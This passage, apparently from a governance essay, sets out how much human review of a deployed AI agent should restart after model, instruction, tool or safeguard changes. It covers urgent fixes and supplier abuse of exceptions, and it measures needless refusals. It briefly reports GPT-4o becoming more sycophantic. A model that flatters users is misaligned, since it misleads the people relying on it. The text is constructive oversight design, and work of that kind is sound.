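| New foundation model or fine-tuning | Full: a person approves every action again | Replayed cases, fresh test cases and a new live record, with old evidence at a small fraction chosen in advance |
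| Reworded instructions | Partial: the steps they govern and any later steps | Several replays of stored cases, then extra sampling of live ones |
| Updated tool or data source | Partial: the tasks that use it | Tests of those tasks, including cases where the tool fails |
| New tool or wider permission | Full for the new actions | The same stages as for a new agent, plus a check that old tasks don't set off the new actions |
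| Memory that grows with use | None, unless results get worse for long-standing patients | Separate samples of new and long-standing patients |
| Tighter safeguard | None | A count of needless refusals |
| Looser safeguard | Full for the actions it limited | Tests without the safeguard, then supervised use |
| New group of users or patients | Full for that group | Supervised cases from that group |
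| Unannounced supplier change | Full until someone identifies the change | Whatever the identified change requires |
| Return to a validated version | None, if everything else is the same | One run of the fixed tests |
| Many small changes | Full, once decisions differ from the validated version's by more than a preset share | The same evidence as for a new model |

When several changes arrive together, the strictest reset should apply. The organisation should also test the changes in combination, because each can look beneficial alone, as OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o did.

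Resets can also discourage safety fixes. Suppose the retailer's agent now issues 5,000 small refunds an hour and pays five of them twice. The supplier offers a corrected model, but installing it would require employees to approve every refund for weeks. A manager might well keep the faulty version and accept the loss. The same incentive would be dangerous at a clinic whose agent missed a drug interaction.

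Urgent fixes could take effect immediately if they only reduce what the agent can do, for example by blocking a drug or a second payment. Other urgent fixes could start with heavier sampling instead of full review, under a permission that lapses after two weeks unless the organisation has finished the tests. OpenAI's Sunday-night edit to GPT-4o's instructions was of this second kind. Requiring full validation first would have left users with the more sycophantic version for longer.

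Suppliers could abuse the exception by calling an ordinary update a safety fix. The organisation should therefore require urgent fixes to contain no other changes, and check this by comparing the old and new versions on stored cases. If decisions change on requests unrelated to the fault, the ordinary reset should apply.
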